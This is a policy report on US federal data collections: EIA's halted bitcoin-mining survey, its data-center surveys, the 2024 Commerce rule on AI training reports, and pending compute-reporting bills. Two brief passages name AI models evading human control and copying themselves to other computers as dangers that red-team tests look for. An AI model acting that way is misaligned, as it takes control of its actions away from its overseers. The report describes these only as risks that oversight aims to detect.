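On January 24, 2024, EIA asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for emergency approval of Form EIA-862, the Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities Survey. OMB approved it two days later, according to the *Notice of Agreement* (2024) that later settled the dispute over the survey. Rowe (2024) reported that EIA sent the form to 82 companies. Miners would have to report on the last Friday of each month, from February 23 until the approval expired on July 31, for a total of six reports.

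OMB's default limits would normally have ruled out both the monthly reports and the first deadline, which came only 28 days after approval.

On February 9 EIA also began the ordinary process by publishing a notice that proposed running the survey for three years and invited comments until April 9. Miners were already required to answer the survey when EIA published the notice.

Two plaintiffs sued on February 22, the day before the first deadline. They were Riot Platforms, which mines bitcoin in Rockdale, Texas, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*. They asked for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue quickly to keep things as they are until a full hearing.

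Judge Alan Albright granted the request on February 23, hours before the answers were due. He barred the government from making Riot or the council's members respond and from collecting the survey data. He also ordered the government to set aside any answers it already had and not to share them. The order was set to last until March 8.

EIA had decided that same day not to enforce the survey before March 22, according to Earthjustice's *Texas bitcoin miners dont have to report energy usage yet*. EIA was responding to the lawsuit, but its offer to wait a month weakened its claim that it needed the answers urgently.

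On Monday, February 26, EIA's administrator, Joseph DeCarolis, told OMB he was ending the emergency collection, and OMB approved this immediately. Another trade group, the Chamber of Digital Commerce, asked to join the lawsuit the same day. On Tuesday the lawyers told Albright they had a deal in principle, and he cancelled Wednesday's hearing.

The parties filed the settlement terms on March 1. EIA agreed to destroy every answer it had received and any that arrived later. It also agreed to replace the February 9 notice with a new one, allow another 60 days for comments, and use ordinary clearance if it still wanted a mining survey. The government paid $2,199.45 to settle any claim for legal costs.

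It is unclear whether EIA ever published the replacement notice. No mining survey seems to have followed. When EIA turned to data centers in March 2026, Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers* described the mining survey only as halted by a lawsuit.

### What counts as an emergency

The Paperwork Reduction Act allows emergency clearance under 44 U.S.C. § 3507(j), and OMB's regulation at 5 CFR 1320.13 sets out the procedure. The head of the agency must determine that the information is essential to the agency's mission and that the agency needs it before the ordinary process would end. The agency must also be unable to follow the ordinary process for at least one of these reasons:

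- following it is reasonably likely to result in public harm;
- an unanticipated event has occurred;
- following it is reasonably likely to prevent or disrupt the collection, or to make the agency miss a deadline set by a statute or a court.

The regulation also requires the agency to show that it has taken all practicable steps to consult the public and other agencies about reducing the burden. An emergency collection can last no more than 180 days after OMB receives the request. For a request received on January 24, that period ended on July 22, so OMB's expiration date of July 31 was apparently nine days too late.

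EIA based its request on public harm, arguing that miners' growing electricity use, together with a "major cold snap," could strain the grid, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*. The miners called this "facially absurd." Albright thought they could probably show that EIA's support for the request fell "far short of justifying such an action."

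EIA had trouble meeting the test mostly because of timing. It had to connect the harm to the months it would lose by using the ordinary process. But a January cold snap would be over before the first answers arrived in late February, and most of the later reports would cover spring and early summer.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group that filed a brief in the case, gave a better reason, arguing that officials needed the data to prevent outages and price spikes in extreme weather the following winter. But an ordinary clearance might well have been finished by then. At the nine-month average that the Niskanen Center reported, a form ready in January would win approval in October. EIA could reasonably have replied that October was too late because grid planners need time to collect several months of figures and act on them, though that is a different argument from the one about the cold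 snap.

The second reason on the list would have been no easier to prove. The miners' complaint cited President Biden's executive order on digital assets and concerns that members of Congress had raised about mining. Given that attention, EIA would have struggled to call the growth of mining unanticipated.

### The miners' claims and what the judge left open

The plaintiffs called the survey "contrived and self-inflicted urgency, and invasive government data collection." Their more specific complaints were about cost, secrecy and motive.

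Albright accepted that the cost of filling in the form would cause the miners irreparable harm without an order. A plaintiff who only stands to lose money usually can't show this, because the other side can pay it back later. But companies generally can't recover this kind of cost from the federal government, even if the form turns out to be unlawful. Albright also relied on the threat of prosecution and the disclosure of proprietary information.

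Nearly every compulsory business form costs money to complete, carries a penalty for not responding and requires private information. If other judges follow Albright's reasoning, companies will often be able to show irreparable harm, and the agency will have to win by showing that it followed the rules. EIA had taken a procedural shortcut, so it was vulnerable on that point.

The secrecy claim was that miners would have to "divulge confidential, sensitive, and proprietary information," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Group Wins Pause on Energy Use Data Disclosure to DOE* (2024). This is plausible for mining. Electricity is one of a miner's largest costs, so a rival who knew a site's power use could make a decent guess at its output and profit.

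The miners also alleged that the request "was driven by forces outside of EIA," citing the executive order, which favored reducing the climate effects of digital assets, and the letters from Congress. The oil companies had made a similar argument against Form EIA-28 and lost, partly because they couldn't point to a question that was useless for energy planning. The miners would probably have had the same trouble, since data on a mine's electricity use is relevant to energy planning regardless of who prompted the request.

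The two sides also disagreed about whether miners endanger the grid. Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit department of energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024) quotes a passage saying that miners are among the first customers to have their power cut when the grid is under strain. That would make them less of a threat in a cold snap, but it is also a reason to collect the data, because grid operators need to know how large the miners' load is to plan for it shutting down.

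Albright ruled one day after the miners sued, and only on what they were likely to prove. He never made a final decision on whether the emergency approval was lawful, and the miners agreed not to pursue the question. The government admitted no wrongdoing.

He also didn't decide whether EIA may survey miners through ordinary clearance. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary, the miners' claims were about procedure under the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. The Sierra Club argued that EIA already had the power to collect the data and needed the emergency approval only for speed. The 1974 wording about "major energy consumption" supports this. The agreement didn't take that power away, but it left miners free to challenge any future survey.

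### Voluntary pilots in 2026

EIA moved more slowly with data centers. On March 25, 2026, it announced three voluntary pilot studies, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies operating data centers in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

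Tristan Abbey, EIA's administrator since the previous September, described the pilots to Reuters as "a data exploration exercise" that would eventually lead to a "mainstay-type survey." The first questions included whether data centers had backup power and what fuel it used.

An earlier voluntary effort had drawn few responses. EIA approached 50 data centers as part of its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, and only 13 (26 percent) responded, according to EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021). EIA had no reliable list of the country's data centers, so it drew its sample from CoStar, a commercial property database. Without a full list, a statistician can't tell what share of the industry has answered, so finding 196 companies was itself useful progress.

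Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged EIA in a letter to go further and make data centers and other large power users report every year (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Utilities rely partly on data centers' demand forecasts when deciding whether to build new lines and power plants, and they often pass the cost on to households. If the forecasts are too high, households may pay for equipment that nobody needs. The senators also cited a warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, that ten of 16 regional grids faced an elevated or high risk of shortages.

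Seven technology companies had pledged on March 4 to pay for the power their data centers needed, and the senators wanted data to check whether the companies kept that pledge. The data they requested included hourly and peak consumption, the prices companies paid, and how much energy AI servers used compared with ordinary cloud computing. They also asked EIA to publish the information.

*Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, compared the situation to the 1970s oil crisis. The problem then was scarce fuel and now is rising demand for electricity, but in both periods officials lacked figures that only companies had.

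In a reply to Warren dated April 9, EIA (2026) explained that the pilots were voluntary because it was running them under an existing OMB generic clearance, which requires responses to be voluntary. Not all generic clearances have this condition, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has one for surveys that companies must answer.

EIA could start under the existing approval without publishing new notices or waiting for comments. Abbey also thought the pilots were necessary to find out which questions would get good answers. EIA asked each site only some of the questions, depending on the site's location, to limit the burden. The results wouldn't count as official statistics, but EIA could use them in research papers.

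EIA had asked for the first answers by May 2026. Abbey wrote in the letter that the agency would evaluate them, revise the questionnaire and run a second round of pilots in at least three more states. It expected to finish both rounds by September 30, 2026. After studying the results, it "currently" planned to develop one or more mandatory surveys through the ordinary notice-and-comment process.

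In the letter, the September 30, 2026 date applies only to the pilots, and Abbey gave no date for the mandatory survey. A later release, on April 15, from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) described a mandatory survey "following completion of its pilot surveys no later than September 30, 2026," wording that could apply the date to either the pilots or the mandatory survey. Particle.news' *EIA Plans Mandatory Nationwide Survey of Data Center Energy Use* wrongly reported that the mandatory survey would be in place by then.

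EIA doesn't appear to have published the pilots' results. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found none in late November. Outsiders therefore don't know how many of the 196 companies answered, or whether the second round finished on time.

### The proposed national survey

On November 27, 2026, EIA published a notice for Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey. It would cover every American data center designed to supply at least 1 megawatt to its computing equipment. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and to spend a total of 12,200 hours on the form, or about 8.7 hours each. It values that time at about $1.16 million, or roughly $827 per respondent. The first survey, in 2027, would collect data for 2026.

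The definition of a data center covers separate buildings and clearly marked parts of buildings that house servers, storage or network equipment, along with their supporting power and cooling systems. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling must also report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A bitcoin mine might fit this description, though its machines do only one kind of calculation.

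EIA proposes to collect the answers under a CIPSEA confidentiality pledge and publish only totals and averages. The senators would get less than the public data they had asked for.

An audit in Texas suggests that data center operators care about secrecy. On the governor's instructions, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, sent more than 250 questions to over 400 data center projects and promised to keep individual answers confidential. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), 95 percent of the projects responded. When ERCOT then asked for permission to publish their individual energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates, only six were open to it. An ERCOT official thought some companies were worried about revealing exact locations, so ERCOT offered to name only the county.

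The Texas response rate was far above the 26 percent EIA got for its 2018 pilot, but secrecy may not be the main reason. The governor had ordered the audit, and the projects presumably didn't want to annoy the operator of the grid they depended on. The refusals more clearly show that companies that had already done the work of answering didn't want the public to read their answers, even with state legislators preparing bills against them.

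According to Voltgrid News, EIA's notice doesn't list the survey questions or state whether companies must answer them. EIA's April letter suggests the survey will be mandatory, and the 2018 pilot shows why EIA would want it to be. But until EIA publishes the form, operators can't tell exactly what EIA will ask or what might happen if they don't respond.

The public has until January 26, 2027 to comment, so the industry's full response isn't available yet. The Data Center Coalition, its main trade group, has already objected that a House bill on power costs would "single out the data center industry," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). The coalition could make the same objection to Form EIA-872, but it would be weaker because EIA also surveys energy use in factories and other commercial buildings.

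After the comment period, EIA has to publish a second notice and get OMB's approval. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes* proposed a similar form, a yearly survey of manufacturers' energy use, in February 2026, and EIA published the second notice on May 5. If Form EIA-872 moves as quickly, its second notice would appear around the end of February 2027, and OMB would have until about the end of April to decide. A dispute over secrecy or the survey's questions could delay it, but EIA has allowed itself far more time than it did for the survey of miners.

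### Asking the utilities instead

Congress has also chosen to collect some of the data from utilities instead of data centers. Utilities already report their sales to EIA each year on Form EIA-861, but they generally divide customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would make utilities report the electricity they sell to data centers separately. The Senate passed the bill 62–33 in November, and 商傳媒 reports that it cleared Congress on December 1.

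As introduced, the bill's reporting section covered sites whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or data storage equipment, including equipment used for AI and cryptocurrency. It excluded equipment that only supports another business, such as the servers in a car factory (Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026)).

Utilities are convenient respondents because they meter electricity to bill for it and have less reason than a data center to hide the total. But they can't report power that a data center generates for itself, and more operators are considering their own gas or nuclear plants. Utilities may also find it hard to classify a customer that rents out part of an office building for servers.

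The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a proposal for utilities to report customers using 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒. NERC has proposed reliability standards for computing sites in the same size range that connect to high-voltage lines.

Better figures are needed because researchers now have to estimate data centers' electricity use indirectly. A Harvard-led team used building footprints and power capacity to estimate that 403 of the largest American data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 2 percent of the country's electricity, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. For Virginia, the team's figure was about 15 percent of the state's electricity sales, while the state's largest utility estimated that data centers bought 28 percent of what it sold there. The two figures cover different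 data centers and customers, so the team's estimate isn't necessarily wrong, but a utility planning a power line would want to know which to use.

### Which answers would reveal computing capacity

EIA designed these surveys to measure electricity, but some of the answers would also help someone estimate how much computing a site can do. EIA hasn't released the final questions, so the table is based on the topics from the pilots, the threshold in the November notice and the senators' request.

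| Topic | What it would reveal about computing capacity |
|---|---|
| Design capacity for computing equipment | The most power the computers can draw, which limits how many can run at once |
| Yearly electricity use | Average activity over the year, including cooling |
| Power usage effectiveness | The share of electricity that reaches the computers |
| Number and type of servers | A fairly direct measure, if the form separates AI servers from others |
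| Energy used by AI servers and by cloud servers | The rough size of the AI part of the site |
| On-site generation | Power missing from the utility's figures |
| Cooling system | A hint, since dense AI servers often need liquid cooling |
| Backup power, floor area and year built | Very little |

Power usage effectiveness is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. Suppose a data center uses 438,000 megawatt-hours in a year, an average of 50 megawatts, and reports a ratio of 1.25. Its computing equipment then uses an average of 40 megawatts. If that equipment is all AI servers, and each AI chip uses 1.6 kilowatts including its share of the rest of the server, the site has about 25,000 chips.

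That answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chips average only 1 kilowatt because they are older or often idle, there are 40,000. If half the power goes to ordinary cloud servers, the first estimate falls to 12,500. Two sites with the same number of chips can also differ greatly in computing power, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. An official with only the energy figures could pick out the largest sites but couldn't rank them reliably by compute.

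A question about the number and type of servers would narrow the range most. EIA listed "server metrics" among its pilot topics but did not publish what they were, so they could be anything from a count of AI servers to an average rate of use. Some operators might not know how many servers of each type they house, because many data centers rent space and power to other companies. The landlord meters the electricity but has no particular reason to know which chips a tenant has installed.

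None of the topics would show whether a site trains new AI models or serves customers, or which developer is using it. A developer could also spread one training run over several sites owned by different companies, and each company would file its own form.

Yearly reports would miss recent growth as well. The 2027 survey would cover 2026, so a cluster that started running in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 survey. That delay hardly matters for a national electricity estimate, but a developer could train and release several models in the meantime.

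## The attempt to require reports on AI training, 2023 to 2025

On January 26, 2024, the day OMB approved the survey of bitcoin miners, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a compulsory survey to companies developing the most advanced AI models. BIS asked about the training itself, which can't be determined from electricity figures. In September 2024 it proposed replacing this one-time survey with quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025.

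### What the order of October 2023 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Section 705 of that act already lets the President demand information from companies, so Biden didn't need a new law.

The order applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models," which are large, general-purpose AI models that perform well, or could easily be changed to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how they protected the training process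 and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. This applied even to an owner that never trained a model and only rented out the machines.

Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it, so Biden used compute as a substitute for capability until Commerce set its own criteria. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

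Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. He relied on emergency economic powers for these rules instead of the Defense Production Act. The cloud companies would report on their customers' activity, much as a utility can report how much electricity a data center buys.

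### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued its survey two days before the 90-day deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said at Stanford's Hoover Institution that the government was preparing to use the Defense Production Act this way, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, called the survey a pilot. BIS described it in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as mandatory for companies the agency had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use models. Companies that only owned clusters therefore seem to have been left out.

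BIS did get answers, since it wrote that it had "collected information" through the survey. It didn't say how many companies received the questions or how many replied. If fewer than ten companies received them, BIS might not have needed OMB clearance.

### Who would have had to report

BIS published its proposed rule on September 11, 2024 and gave the public 30 days to comment. The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It did not exempt universities or nonprofits.

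BIS kept the order's main training threshold but changed several of the other conditions.

| Condition | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
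| Speed of the cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | A single data center | No such condition |

The proposed rule dropped the single-site condition, which would have let an owner split a cluster between two neighboring data centers and report neither. Machines at both sites would still count as one cluster if fast enough data center networking connected them, even indirectly through other machines.

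Other wording left gaps. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. A company that had owned its cluster for years could have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS also defined training to include initial training and later fine-tuning, but didn't say whether a developer had to add together the operations used in each. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total would be over the threshold but neither stage would be.

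### Whether 80,000 chips cross the line

Suppose a company buys 80,000 chips for one cluster with a fast enough network. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, which is close to the rating of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024. The cluster's maximum speed is:

80,000 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^19 operations per second

That is 20 percent below the threshold, so the company doesn't have to report. It would have to report only if it had more than 100,000 of these chips.

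Many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. At 8 bits, the same 80,000 chips reach 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, well over the threshold. BIS asked for the theoretical maximum "for AI training" but didn't specify a number format. The company could have argued for counting 16-bit operations, and BIS could have replied that developers can train with 8-bit numbers.

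BIS did settle two other questions about counting operations. Chipmakers sometimes advertise a higher speed that assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data, a feature called sparsity, and the rule excluded that extra speed. It also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, as the industry usually does.

The training threshold can apply even when the cluster threshold doesn't. If the 80,000 chips achieve 40 percent of their 16-bit maximum during training, they perform 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second and pass 10^26 operations after about 36 days. Whoever ran the training would then have to report it, although the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster. Twenty thousand chips could do the same work in about five months.

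### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

Companies above either threshold would have had to email BIS a short quarterly notice, due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The notice would have covered their current activities and their plans for the next six months.

For example, a developer planning in April 2025 to begin a large training run in September would have disclosed it by April 15. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one, though it could have asked for more time to clarify. If BIS had sent its questions within a week, it could have had answers by late May, more than three months before training began.

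After the activity stopped, a company had to keep filing every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing to report. If the developer finished that run in November 2025 and planned no others, it would have had to file these confirmations until October 2027. This let BIS tell a company that had stopped training large models from one that had merely stopped filing.

BIS's detailed questions had to cover training, model weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. BIS didn't list a cluster's location or computing power, although Biden had ordered cluster owners to report both. It could still have asked about them, because its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, concluded that this wording would give BIS extremely broad and flexible power to gather information.

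BIS promised to treat all the answers as confidential under section 705(d), which restricts disclosure but not use.

### How the rule differed from an ordinary industrial-base survey

BIS proposed to add the reports to its regulations on industrial-base surveys and to use the generic clearance it already had for those surveys, although the AI reports would have worked quite differently.

| | Ordinary industrial-base survey | Proposed AI reports |
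|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Usually once | Every quarter |
| Respondents | Sometimes thousands | Between zero and 15 at first |
| Period covered | Mostly present and past conditions, with some forecasts | Current activities and plans for the next six months |
| Use of the answers | Mainly a report on the whole industry | Decisions that could concern particular models |

BIS launched its survey of older chips in the same month as its AI survey, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Announces Industrial Base Survey*. Officials could use totals for most of the work on older chips, because they needed to know what share of companies depended on Chinese chips but usually not which companies did.

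The AI reports would have been much less useful if they had been combined into totals. BIS wanted to know which models were secure enough to build into products essential to national defense, so it had to look at each model. It also wanted to decide whether the government should encourage companies to develop certain kinds of model, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* noted that this could mean government funding. A developer with weak security might have lost a defense contract because of its answers. Using the reports this way is closer to regulatory use than statistical use, although the rule didn't require developers to meet a safety standard or get permission to train a model.

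The range of zero to 15 companies is surprisingly vague for an agency that had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier. BIS may have known more than it could publish without hinting at a company's answers. It did write that the order's compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," so the rule mostly concerned models that companies had yet to train.

### The arguments over the rule

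BIS had to connect these reports to national defense. It argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that more capable models could improve their products. The defense industry would therefore need such models to keep up with foreign competitors. BIS concluded that the government had to know who could build them, whether they were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could sabotage or misuse them.

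Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act was the right law for requiring these reports. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, noted that Biden had taken the power to demand them from a "Cold War–era law" on national defense. Yet concerns about broader social harms, including discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs, had driven the order.

The legal case was stronger for questions about computing clusters than for questions about how models behave. A count of large clusters measures industrial capacity, the usual subject of section 705 surveys, about as directly as a count of foundries does. A test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers has much less to do with capacity. BIS could reply that the military can't depend on a product that might behave unpredictably, but that argument would apply to a great many products. A rule limited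 to computing power would have been easier to defend, but officials would have learned much less from it about how dangerous the models were.

The burden in hours was modest for companies of this size. BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. That is about 30 times the 11 hours BIS estimates for an average response to its ordinary surveys, but all the likely respondents were what it called "well-resourced technology companies." The open-ended questions were a better reason to object, because a developer couldn't know what BIS would ask next quarter or how much work the answer would take.

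Leaks were a more serious worry. BIS would have held descriptions of how each leading developer protected its weights and of the dangerous abilities that testers had found in its models. A foreign intelligence service could have used these records to decide what to steal and how. The criminal penalty for officials who disclose answers would do little to stop a hacker. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it.

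Supporters mostly wanted BIS to collect more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked for fuller quarterly reports on red-team results and safety practices, a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware, and a confidential way for workers to contact the government (Chaudhry, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, 2024). *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, also recommended letting employees and third parties report voluntarily.

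These suggestions addressed a weakness, because BIS would have learned mainly what companies chose to tell it. Employees can count the chips in a data center, and a registry would have given BIS figures to check against the reports.

The best argument for the rule was early warning. BIS wanted "timely information on the safety and security of large AI models," and six months' notice would have given officials time to prepare for a model before its developer finished it. Developers change their plans and may not know in April how long they will keep training a model in the fall, but officials would still have learned more from a rough quarterly forecast than from a yearly report on the previous year's electricity use.

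### After the order was revoked

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Section 705 was still in force, and an older executive order had already delegated the power to Commerce, so BIS could in principle have finished the rule. But the revocation ended Biden's instruction to collect the reports, and BIS had cited his order as part of the rule's legal authority.

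BIS doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal in the months that followed. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reports that the rule was still on Commerce's spring 2025 agenda. It was listed under "Final Rule Stage," but that list seems to mix pending rules with completed ones, so the listing is weak evidence that anyone was working on the rule.

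BIS never put the quarterly reporting rule into effect. By 2026, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of Commerce's agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, didn't list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so BIS may have withdrawn the proposal without the firm mentioning it.

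The government therefore compelled companies to report data on AI training at least once, through the survey of January 2024. EIA agreed to destroy the bitcoin miners' answers, but BIS has announced no similar step for the AI developers' answers and doesn't appear to have published any findings from them. The secrecy rule in section 705(d) still protects the developers' answers, because it never depended on Biden's order.

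As of December 2026, the federal government does not appear to require companies to report training compute. Trump signed an order on advanced AI in June 2026 that gives the government limited access to some models before release. The order explicitly prohibits licensing and preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the Congressional Research Service describes the oversight as voluntary. In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press reported was also voluntary.

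## What a compute reporting law could take from these collections

Congress has not passed a law that makes companies report their compute, so the drafters of one can still choose features from the older collections. Which features they should choose depends mostly on what officials want to do with the answers.

### What the government would need to know

At a minimum, officials would need to know who owns each large cluster, where it is, how fast it can run, and which training runs pass a threshold. One company often owns the machines while another trains models on them, so a law would probably need one form for owners and another for developers.

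*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the duties a government might impose into four groups. Developers would give notice before a very large training run, describe their physical security and cybersecurity, and share the results of safety tests. Companies would also report large data centers and large cloud jobs for foreign customers.

Some of this information is useful as a total. A grid planner needs to know how much computing capacity companies are adding in Virginia, and a congressional committee may want to know how fast the country's capacity is growing. Neither needs to know which companies own it. But an official who wants to inspect a cluster or ask about a training run planned for the spring needs a named company's figures.

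### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill closest to a law on training compute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The 2024 Commerce proposal left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

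A developer of such a model would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce if, over 36 months, it and its affiliates had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that had raised billions but sold nothing would not have to register, because it would fail the revenue test. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it.

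The registration form would not include the developer's chips, the location of its clusters or the number of operations it used. Officials would learn which large developers had passed 10^26 operations, but not by how much. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no duty for companies that own clusters but don't train models.

Another House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write disclosure rules. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*, the bill could cover a model that meets any of four criteria, including training with more than 10^26 operations and having over 10 million monthly users. The law firm Alston & Bird describes what seems to be the same bill as requiring information on the computing power used to train and run a model.

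Two more bills would apply to data centers. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed that sites with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts report their electricity and water use, which the government would publish, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A House bill would make AI data centers above 50 megawatts report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Officials could find large sites from these reports, but they would still have to estimate the computing power inside.

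A fifth bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes well beyond reporting. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts a push for laws on data centers and advanced models, but calls the scope and timing uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

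### Four lasting collections compared

| | Census business surveys | Section 705 surveys | EIA energy forms | FCC broadband reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty | Title 13 provides for a business census every five years and allows surveys in between | The President may require reports from "any person" | Two 1974 acts let officials demand energy data, and a 1977 act orders a financial report | A 2020 act orders the FCC to collect data on where service is available |
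| Penalty | Up to $500 for refusing and $10,000 for a willfully false answer | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison, plus contempt for defying a court order | Up to $13,273 a day in 2025 | Base fine of $15,000 for each missed filing |
| Secrecy | Only sworn staff see a company's answers | Officials may not publish answers unless national defense requires it | Varies by form, from public to secret | Public, except subscriber counts and some technical details |
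| Permitted use | Statistical only | Not limited by the statute | Statistical only under a CIPSEA pledge, otherwise also enforcement | Regulation and subsidy decisions |
| Checking | Staff review and follow-up questions | Staff review, with drafts returned for correction | Staff review, with a power to inspect premises and records | Audits and public challenges |
| Termination date | None | December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | None | None |

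The Census Bureau has the strongest secrecy protections and the smallest fine. Outsiders check the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) data the most, but only because the agency publishes the answers it collects. A drafter therefore can't just combine the best version of each feature.

### A duty in the statute, and daily penalties

Congress could write the duty itself into law by requiring every owner of a cluster above a stated speed to report its capacity each quarter. A new President couldn't end that duty by revoking an order, and a company probably couldn't escape it because of a missing control number. But if the stated speed stopped making sense, Congress would have to pass another law to change it.

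The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by letting the Under Secretary change the 10^26 threshold, but only upward. The Under Secretary must consider efficiency improvements, but these let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, which would often be a reason to lower the threshold. An official who disliked the law could also raise the threshold until it covered almost nobody, much as the Treasury used an exemption clause to release American companies from ownership reporting. The bill limits this risk somewhat by requiring the threshold to cover developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. A fixed range, say between 10^25 and 10^27, would let officials adjust the threshold in either direction without letting them end the program.

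A compute reporting law could easily borrow penalties that grow each day. An operator that filed 90 days late would owe at most $500 under the census law and about $1.2 million under the energy law. Under Warner's bill, it could owe $4.5 million if it had been negligent and $9 million if it had acted knowingly. The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to register, or $900,000 over 90 days, and up to $1 million a day for violating its reporting section. That section also contains the registration duty, so the drafters should specify which penalty applies to a failure to register.

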